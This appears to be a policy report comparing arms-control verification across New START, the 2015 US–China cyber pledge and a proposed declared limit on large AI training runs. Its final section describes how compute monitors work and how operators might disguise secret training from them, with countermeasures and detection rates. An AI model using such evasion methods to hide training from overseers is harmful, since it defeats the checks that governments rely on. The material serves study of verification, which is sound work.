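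Biological weapons programmes are also harder to audit than nuclear ones. Uranium is scarce, and a nuclear plant cannot produce more of it than it takes in. A few bacteria can grow into a large batch within days, and staff can destroy the batch just as quickly. An inspector who counted every vial in a laboratory would learn little about what was made there a month earlier.

AI research under civilian cover is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme than Iraq's nuclear programme. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes and give the copy to an army without depleting its own stock. The same image-recognition software might guide a delivery drone or an attack drone, so the only difference may be the user's intent. The State Department has similar trouble separating Iran's permitted medical and defensive biological research from weapons work. If the United States and China exchanged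 yearly lists of their military AI laboratories, every entry could be true and the most important project could still be missing. The other side might learn of that project only through a defector or an accident.

Supporters of limits on AI training reasonably reply that large data centres are much easier to see than laboratories. A biological weapons laboratory can fit inside a hospital, while the data centres that train the largest models cover many hectares, need large power lines and cooling systems, and hold tens of thousands of specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. Inspectors could count the chips and, much as they did at the South African enrichment plant, compare electricity use with the declared work.

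This makes a limit on very large training runs a more promising subject for declarations than AI research in general. However, seeing a building does not reveal what happens inside it, and a satellite photograph of the fertiliser plant at Al Qaim would not have done so. Much military AI does not need a giant data centre, since a small team with a few machines can adapt an existing model to recognise tanks. Counting chips also would not show whether China was keeping the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

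## New START: declared numbers with and without inspections

Missiles are far easier to count than laboratories or software, so the treaties that limited them show more clearly what inspections add to declarations. New START, the last of these treaties, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. For the first nine years, each government declared its forces and let the other inspect them. For the next three, the declarations continued without inspections. In the final three, Russia stopped declaring its forces and said only that it was keeping to the limits.

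New START's main limits did not change between 2018 and 2026, so comparing the periods with and without inspections is close to a natural experiment. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine confounds the comparison, because it gave the United States new reasons to distrust Russia.

### How the checks fitted together

Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the declared total left out some usable weapons.

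Twice a year each government gave the other its totals, including the number of warheads on the missiles at each base. Between updates it had to report changes as they happened. When a missile left the factory, for example, the owner had to report it within 48 hours, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Each missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could check against the database. The two governments sent more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life, according to Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026).

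These records were useful mainly because they could be checked against one another. If Russia moved a missile from its silo to a storage depot, it had to notify the United States and report fewer deployed warheads at the silo's base in its next update. A satellite might photograph the move, and an inspector at the depot could read the missile's serial number. To hide the missile, Russia would have had to falsify several records consistently and avoid satellite detection during the move.

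As in the agreements of the 1970s, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. They also accepted a ban on concealment, but Schneider (2023) points out in *The Death of the New START Treaty* that the ban exempted some practices at missile bases.

Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. The inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that the hosts at a missile or submarine base then declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, but each needed its own cover. Because the hosts had to declare the numbers before they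 knew which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught if any number was false.

By the State Department's count, the two sides carried out 328 inspections in all. Their combined quota for nine years was 324, so both governments seem to have used nearly every inspection they were allowed until the pandemic.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose a government declares 100 items, five of the entries are false, and inspectors check 18 items at random. They miss the fraud only if all five false items are among the 82 they leave alone. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

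1 − (82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.64

Checking fewer than a fifth of the items gives a 64% chance of detection. If the five items were never on the list, the chance is zero, because inspectors draw their sample from the list. Finding undeclared missiles depended on satellites and informants.

The real odds of catching a false warhead count were lower. Inspectors could check warhead counts only on the ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. If five of 100 missiles had false entries, ten random checks would catch at least one of them 42% of the time. Russia also had many more than 100 missiles. With 500 missiles, the chance is about 40% a year if 25 entries are false and about 10% if only five are.

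Inspectors could improve on these figures by using intelligence to choose a suspicious base. A government that cheated also had to avoid detection in every later year of inspections, and being caught even once would have had very serious consequences. Still, the inspections were much better suited to exposing widespread falsification than to finding a few extra warheads.

### How the checks stopped

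The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. The data exchanges and notifications continued, even after Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 Russia gave advance notice of a test of its new long-range missile, the Sarmat, as the treaty required.

In August 2022 the United States notified Russia that it intended to resume inspections, and Russia refused. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia complained that the attempt would create "unilateral advantages" for the United States, and invoked a clause that lets a party temporarily exempt certain facilities. The State Department replied that Russia had named no conditions at any specific facility that would justify an exemption. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, where the two sides were due to discuss the dispute.

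President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications on 28 February, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own twice-yearly data from March and its notifications from June. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight.

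The U.S. Department of State reported that it still told Russia about missile launches under a 1988 agreement and about major bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement.

Washington also voluntarily published one of its totals in May 2023, 1,419 deployed warheads, according to The Moscow Times (2023). This number was much less useful to a Russian analyst than a treaty declaration, which would have listed warheads base by base and come with a right to count some of them.

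### How the American findings changed

The Senate approved New START on the condition that the executive branch submit a yearly report, separate from the general compliance report, that would either certify that Russia was complying or explain why the executive branch could not certify this. *Trust Without Verification* (Schneider, 2022) quotes the State Department's certification for 2021. The Arms Control Association describes the finding for 2022, and *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) describes the one for 2023. The State Department's 2025 report covers 2024.

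| Year assessed | What Russia provided under the treaty | American finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data and notifications, but no inspections | Russia was in compliance with the treaty |
| 2022 | Data and notifications, but no inspections | Unable to determine that Russia kept the warhead limit all year; likely under it at the end of the year |
| 2023 | No data or notifications after February | Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit, but this could not be verified |
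| 2024 | No data, notifications or inspections | Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times |

Russia's compliance was certified for 2021 even though no inspector had visited the country for almost two years. The evidence from earlier inspections may still have been fresh enough in early 2022 and too old by January 2023, but the numbers Russia declared suggest another explanation. In September 2021 it declared 1,458 warheads, 92 below the limit. A year later, in its last declaration, it reported 1,549, one below the limit. If American analysts could estimate the total to within 50 warheads, a hypothetical margin of error, they could have been confident of Russian compliance in 2021 but not in 2022.

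In its report on 2022, the State Department cited both Russia's closeness to the limit and its own "inability to spot-check" Russian declarations, as quoted in The Washington Times (2023). How much inspection an agreement needs therefore depends partly on how close the parties are to its limits.

The evidence was ageing too. In mid-2023 the department warned that its confidence in Russia's adherence "will diminish over time" if the checks did not resume, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. Its report on 2024 fits that prediction, but new intelligence may also have contributed to its suspicion of a small excess, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes to national technical means. Satellites can detect a submarine entering or leaving long-term maintenance, when its warheads come off or go back on. Analysts could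 combine those movements with the last declared loadings, which might explain why the department suspected an excess only during "portions of 2024". Its fuller reasoning is in a classified annex.

Russia's assurances did little to slow the decline. It promised repeatedly, in public and in private, to keep to the limits, including in December 2024. But when American officials raised concerns, it declined to discuss them or provide information that might resolve them. The department recorded the promises but still could not conclude that Russia was complying.

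### How long satellites and old data were enough

The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) concluded that without notifications and inspections, each side could probably still use satellites to monitor the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but its confidence in the number of deployed warheads would fall over time.

Schneider was much more pessimistic in his paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces. He argued that satellites could show a missile but not how many warheads were on it, so Russia might have secretly added warheads at any time in the three years since the last inspection. His paper also cites Paula DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state for verification, who rated the treaty's verifiability as "very, very low" even with inspections.

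Schneider is right that a photograph of a closed missile does not show its warheads, and the State Department agreed that inspections and declarations supplied information that national technical means could not provide on their own. But he does not show that Russia could have added many warheads unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Crews would have to open missiles at many bases, and submarines would have to come into port in turn. This would take months and might well show up in satellite images or intercepted messages. The State Department had "high confidence" that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024.

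Satellites and old data were probably still enough in 2024 to meet Nitze's standard, under which the United States must be able to detect a militarily significant breach in time to respond. A few dozen warheads above the limit of 1,550 would hardly have changed the balance, and the department found that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. But by the end of 2022, satellites and old data were no longer enough to show that Russia was keeping to the exact limit. The department acknowledged that even restoring the inspections would not have removed all doubt about the number.

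Both sides had a stake in this argument. The Biden administration had extended the treaty in 2021 and wanted to save it, while Schneider was a longstanding critic. Outsiders can't check the administration's "high confidence" from the public evidence, but its willingness to report a possible excess counts somewhat in its favour.

### Observance since the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not formally answered Putin's offer to keep the main limits for another year, though President Trump had called it a good idea. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

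*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Six days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no informal understanding to observe the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* (2026).

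Lavrov's condition requires Russia to judge American numbers without American data. If Russian analysts mistakenly concluded that the United States had exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit, Russia could exceed it too while believing it had kept its word. Even a correct count could soon be out of date, because the United States could put nuclear weapons on its bombers within days or weeks. American analysts likewise have to judge Russian numbers without Russian data.

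Talks have not yet produced a replacement for New START. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to negotiate again, but Moscow had received no answer to its proposals (Vedomosti, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that nuclear arms control talks would resume (RIA Novosti, 2026).

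### Missiles can be counted, but model weights can be copied

New START's serial numbers worked because a missile can be in only one place at a time. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which its owner stores as computer files. The nearest equivalent to a serial number for a model is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but every exact copy of the file has the same hash. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre held exactly the declared model without learning anything about a second copy on a military network. If the army had adjusted its copy even slightly, that copy's hash would not match the declaration.

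A declaration about model weights would also go out of date much sooner than one about warheads. A six-month-old count of Russian warheads was still useful because adding hundreds more takes months, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes. Counting the chips used to train models is more like counting missiles, since a government cannot copy a chip as it can a file.

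## The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 the United States and China pledged not to engage in commercial cyber theft. Unlike New START, the pledge covered nothing that inspectors could count, and it provided for no inspections. American officials could still form a view of China's conduct, because violating the pledge required hackers to break into American companies' networks.

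### What the two governments promised

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the pledge in Washington on 25 September 2015. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) states that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, this pledge gave the two governments a common text to cite in a dispute. The Chinese list also affirms, in a passage not limited to hacking, that states should not support the misappropriation of trade secrets.

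The pledge still allowed ordinary espionage. It barred a Chinese officer from stealing an engine design for a Chinese airliner manufacturer, but not from stealing fighter jet plans for China's air force.

The pledge required little change from Washington, since Obama said the United States already did not spy for commercial gain. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had shown American intelligence agencies spying on foreign companies, including the Brazilian oil firm Petrobras. American officials maintained that the agencies did not pass the information to American businesses, but Beijing had no way to verify that claim.

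The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which would meet twice a year, and a hotline for urgent disputes. The attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and a minister would lead the Chinese side. The dialogue's stated purpose was to review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. The meetings gave American officials a regular chance to complain, but neither government had to report on its own compliance. China's delegation included the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that American prosecutors later accused of directing thefts.

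China had never admitted to the hacking it was now promising not to do, so there was no declared baseline for measuring a reduction. According to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and kept sanctions available. He also reported Xi's warning that he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil, given China's population of 1.3 billion.

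### How investigators trace an intrusion

Hackers who enter a company's network usually leave traces, such as malicious software, log entries and connections to outside servers. The company owns these traces and can share them with anyone. Many victims hire a security firm, which compares the break-in with others it has seen and groups those that seem to be the work of the same people.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American cybersecurity firm FireEye, describes the clues the firm uses to link a hacking group to a country, such as the language settings in the malicious software, the hackers' working hours, the servers they use, and the kinds of people and data they target. FireEye conceded that it never finds a "smoking gun" and that hackers can plant false clues. It relies on many small pieces of evidence gathered over years, during which even careful hackers make mistakes.

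Governments can also use intercepted messages and informants, but they do not always publish this evidence, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Security firms are freer to publish because their evidence comes from their clients' networks. In February 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly traced years of corporate theft to the PLA's Unit 61398, releasing the kind of detail that the State Department tends to keep in a classified annex. The chairwoman of the Senate intelligence committee called the findings "essentially correct", while China's foreign ministry called them unfounded.

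Criminal indictments combine the two kinds of evidence. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the same unit with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and the solar panel manufacturer SolarWorld. An indictment has to name people, dates and stolen files, so it is much more specific than a diplomatic complaint. But the five officers have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

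### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere. Its monthly count of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and fell further in the run-up to Xi's visit. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) put the total decline at 90% in two years.

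The hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

FireEye's data came from breaches it was hired to investigate, networks it monitored and sensors in its products. The data therefore covered its customers, and the company acknowledged that its view varied by region. FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because break-ins had become quicker to clean up.

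The more serious gap was that FireEye could not see every route intruders used. American prosecutors later alleged that a Chinese group known as APT10 had been breaking into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems, since about 2014. From there it could reach many clients at once. The 2016 count probably missed some of those intrusions.

### Why the intrusions fell

The order of events rules out some simple explanations.

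| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2013 | Xi begins a campaign against corruption, including in the military |
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five of the unit's officers |
| Mid-2014 | The intrusions FireEye can see begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions on hackers and those who benefit from them |
| August–September 2015 | Newspapers report that sanctions on Chinese companies are in preparation |
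| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| 31 December 2015 | China puts its military cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force |

The decline was already a year old when the pledge was made, so the pledge cannot have started it. The pledge may have prolonged the decline, or Xi may have found it easy to promise something that was already happening, much as the Moscow Treaty recorded cuts that both sides had already announced. FireEye thought the further drop before Xi's visit might have been meant to avoid embarrassment during the summit. It saw no coordinated change in the groups' behavior, which counts against their all having received an order to comply.

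Sanctions also came too late to explain the start of the decline, though the threat of them could explain the decline in the summer of 2015. The 2014 indictments fit the timing better. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Reuters that the indictments, the sanctions threat and Mandiant's 2013 report had all contributed. Mandia had founded Mandiant, so he was partly crediting his own company's work.

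Domestic reform is consistent with both the early fall in theft and its later return. Officers probably carried out some of the theft for private gain, using state equipment, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign would have discouraged this. The reorganisation then drew military hackers towards military work. The indictments of 2014 named army officers, whereas those of late 2018 mostly named people working for or with the Ministry of State Security. We would expect this change if commercial theft had moved from the army to the civilian service, with a lull in between.

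Better concealment probably explains only part of the decline. If the number of intrusions had stayed constant, a 90% fall in detections would mean that FireEye had become one-tenth as likely to detect each one. One group did replace its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them in late 2014. Another used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. A third stopped attacking American organisations but still used American servers to reach victims in Taiwan, India and Japan. The rival security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky told Reuters that they were seeing more Chinese hacking of targets outside the United States, including in Russia, an increase that better concealment would not explain.

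The fall in attacks on American companies was therefore probably real. American pressure and Chinese reform both seem to have contributed, but because they overlapped, the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

### The American findings of violation

American officials were slow to judge whether China was complying. In early 2016 the intelligence agencies told Congress that private experts had found limited continuing cyber activity from China but had not verified that the state was behind it or that the stolen data was used for commercial gain. That June a senior official told Reuters that the government was "still doing an assessment". The agencies' 2017 threat assessment again relied on private experts, who said the volume of activity was well below its level before the pledge. In October 2017 the two governments reaffirmed the pledge at a new round of talks.

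Five months later the United States accused China of breaking the pledge in substance. In March 2018 the U.S. Trade Representative, the office that negotiates trade agreements, concluded that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and theft from them, according to a Congressional Research Service memo. The office had been investigating Chinese practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to impose tariffs. The State Department was more guarded. Asked about such allegations, it told Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, that it was "closely monitoring China's adherence" and pointed to the trade office's conclusion.

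A follow-up in November 2018 found that the attacks had increased since the spring. According to MeriTalk, it drew on security firms' findings, agency reports and officials' public comments, and singled out APT10. That month, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two alleged members of APT10. It said they had acted with the Ministry of State Security and stolen from more than 45 American technology companies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment. Britain, Australia, Japan and other allies issued their own condemnations.

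China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and said that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. The ministry had said much the same before the pledge, so its denial was little evidence of whether China had kept its promise.

The trade office had an interest in the outcome, since a finding against China helped to justify tariffs. IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* described the timing of the November report, shortly before a summit, as an apparent move by hawkish officials to strengthen their case. Some of the supporting evidence also concerned hacking from before the pledge. An October 2018 indictment over the theft of jet engine designs, for example, covered hacking that ended in May 2015. The APT10 case is stronger because the alleged thefts continued into 2018 and several governments endorsed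 the attribution, although they may have relied on much of the same intelligence.

China probably broke the pledge by 2018 at the latest, but that does not mean the decline of 2014 to 2016 was a deception. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, calls Beijing's record on the 2015 deal poor and a reason for vigilance, but still recommends talks. The record suggests that China held back more while the United States was threatening specific penalties than it did afterwards, when the two governments were already in a trade war.

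### The exception for ordinary espionage

To prove a violation, investigators had to show that a Chinese group took the data, that the government directed or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help a business. Suppose, for illustration, that they were 90% sure of the group, 80% sure of the government's role given the group, and 50% sure of the purpose given both. They would be 72% sure that the Chinese state was behind the break-in, but only 36% sure of a violation (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5).

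Purpose is the hardest of these to establish, because the same file can serve an army and a company. FireEye listed ten cases of activity against corporate victims from late 2015 to mid-2016, and none would have proved a violation alone. In one, hackers collected files on navigation software, which could guide a missile or improve a commercial product. In others, they broke into semiconductor firms' networks or installed back doors, with no sign that they had taken data. FireEye wrote that it could not definitively classify such cases without seeing how the data was used, and that use happens inside China. Two American companies hacked in 2016 held government contracts, so the intruders may have been after secrets that the pledge allowed them to steal. APT10 allegedly stole both technology companies' data and the personal details of more than 100,000 U.S. Navy personnel, and the pledge allowed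 the theft of the Navy data.

The government's role could be just as uncertain. In 2017 US prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with stealing navigation technology from the American firm Trimble. The thefts allegedly continued into early 2016, after the pledge. But the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of sponsoring them, so even a conviction would not have shown that China broke the pledge.

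The files taken in a hack sometimes indicate its purpose. Hackers allegedly took SolarWorld's cost data, production data and lawyers' messages while the company was pursuing a trade case against Chinese competitors. This information would have little military use. Several such thefts, each timed to a commercial dispute, would be much better evidence of a commercial motive than one.

### What carries over to military AI

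American officials could judge whether China was keeping the 2015 pledge because each intrusion took place partly on a victim's computers. Victims had their own reasons to investigate, several firms competed to do it, and none of them needed China's permission. A pledge about how a military uses AI within its own forces lacks this advantage. If a Chinese unit lets a drone attack without a person's approval, the people it hits will usually have no way to tell. Software recovered from the wreckage might show that the drone could choose its own target, but perhaps not whether an operator approved that particular attack.

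Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise a similar difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in a section that they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. The same AI model can do legal work in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that meaningful verification of AI limits is impossible. The 2015 case partly answers this, since stealing files involves no change in inventory either, and investigators could still identify many of the thieves. Identifying culprits this way works only for uses of AI that reach someone else's network.

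AI-run cyberattacks are one such use. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and breached roughly four of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, at times making several requests a second. No person could have approved each request at that speed, so Anthropic's records were evidence about human control as well as about who was attacking. Investigators could bring such evidence to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026. If hackers ran a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would not have those records, though investigators might still learn from the victim's logs how fast the attack moved.

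## A declared limit on large AI training runs

Investigators could trace Chinese hacking because it reached other people's computers. Training an AI model leaves no such trail, because the developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights inside its own data centres. But the largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so they are among the few AI activities that governments could plausibly count.

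Daley describes an agreement based on this fact. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, the number of operations the chips perform. An undeclared run above that threshold would violate the agreement. Both governments could keep building larger models as long as they gave warning. Daley thinks this agreement is most plausible when both governments want to avoid surprises and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to last would have little reason to join.

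National laws would oblige laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Daley considers only two countries for simplicity, but a real agreement would also need help from the other states that host many chips.

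### The threshold in chips and months

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four of them would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The examples below use a threshold within that range, 10²⁶ operations.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On the reasonable assumption that a training run achieves 40% of that, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a roughly consistent estimate from Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that a run ten times larger would need at least 200,000 chips. Newer chips are faster, so the same run would need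 fewer of them.

### Declarations alone

Each government might declare where a training run will take place, when it will start, how many chips it will use and how many operations it will perform. Without checks, these declarations would mostly show what each government was willing to admit. They would still be somewhat useful, because the two governments would have to settle early what counts as one run, and either could ask the other to explain a powerful new model that matched no declared run. This would not help with a military model that nobody outside the armed forces ever saw.

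In November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see training start on the new one. The commentary still accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something, because the company had disclosed a similar delay in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A government that lied to a rival about a training run would face no comparable risk in court.

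Even an honest government can declare only the training runs it knows about. According to Epoch AI, the leading American AI laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that compiled its declaration by asking only a few famous companies could miss a great deal.

### What checks would cost and how ready they are

Every check beyond a bare declaration costs the host some secrecy, and only some of them could start soon.

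| Check | What the host gives away | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply records | The size and location of its computing stock | Could start now if manufacturers and buyers open their records |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Little from satellites; electricity records also show outages and spare capacity | Satellites are in use; electricity records need the host's consent |
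| Site inspection | Layout, equipment and security arrangements | Could start now |
| Power meters | When a site is busy, and hints about its experiments | Tests on single chips and in simulation |
| Network recorders | The amount and timing of traffic | A published design |
| Re-running declared work | Models, data and code, unless a secure site protects them | Needs computers that both governments trust |
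| Features built into chips | Records of the chips' work | Partly available, but probably not secure against a state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Could start now |

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a declared data centre. This is practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. China's chip factories would have to open their production records too.

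Chips that companies have already sold are harder to locate. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave about a million unaccounted for, before allowing for smuggling. A million H100s could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, although one owner is very unlikely to have gathered them all. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house the chips in only 15% of cases, partly because it was looking only for the largest sites.

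Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. They add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

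At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, failing to detect smaller sites would not matter much yet. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the threshold, and one with 1,000 would need about eight years.

Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centres draw a large, steady load. But so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

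Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin this immediately. The count would play much the same role as the missile counts under New START, and inspectors could use it to calculate the most computation a site could perform. A data centre with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of that size might carry out one large run together, so inspectors might have to visit fairly small data centres. Inspectors also couldn't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions.

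### Finding out what the chips are doing

A power meter can help distinguish a large training run from answering customers. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls regularly. Answering customers produces a more irregular pattern.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often such detection would raise false alarms. It also warned that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Three studies that autumn supplied some numbers.

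In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took readings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software separated training from the other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. When they disguised the training in four ways, an improved version of the software detected at least 99% of it in three of the four cases.

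*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned what a chip's declared work looked like and flagged anything else, rather than trying to recognise training. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is an excellent result for one chip, but 10,000 chips with the same error rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or monitor only a sample. The method also relies on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If a host had interfered with them, the monitor could miss training without any sign of a problem.

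A meter on a whole data centre would be less intrusive and easier to guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated power data. When the operator made no effort to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of the five-minute samples that contained it and raised false alarms in 1% of those that didn't. When they simulated an operator trying to hide, the method still caught 87% of runs within a day against the most effective countermeasure they found, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per site. At that daily rate, 1,000 data centres would produce roughly one unnecessary inquiry a day, which a secretariat could probably handle. In a small experiment, the countermeasure also nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

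Nobody has yet shown that a power meter can detect training at a real data centre, where other regular loads might set off the detector. A meter that recognises training also does not show whether a run exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could estimate the total from the energy used, but only roughly. Power meters therefore seem most useful at sites whose owners say they do no large training.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction for the same sites. Chips could be wired in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the rest of the building. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires moving far more data between groups. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need to see any code.

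Network recorders could give more detailed evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute cryptographic hashes of everything that passed through, like those proposed for weapons' decision logs. The host would keep the data, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the host to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. Checking 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had misreported one record in a thousand.

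The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building but would not stop the run. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no other cable left the site. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Re-running declared work would give the strongest evidence about what a known site had done. The host would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they got the same results. They could then add up the confirmed work and compare it with the site's total capacity, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

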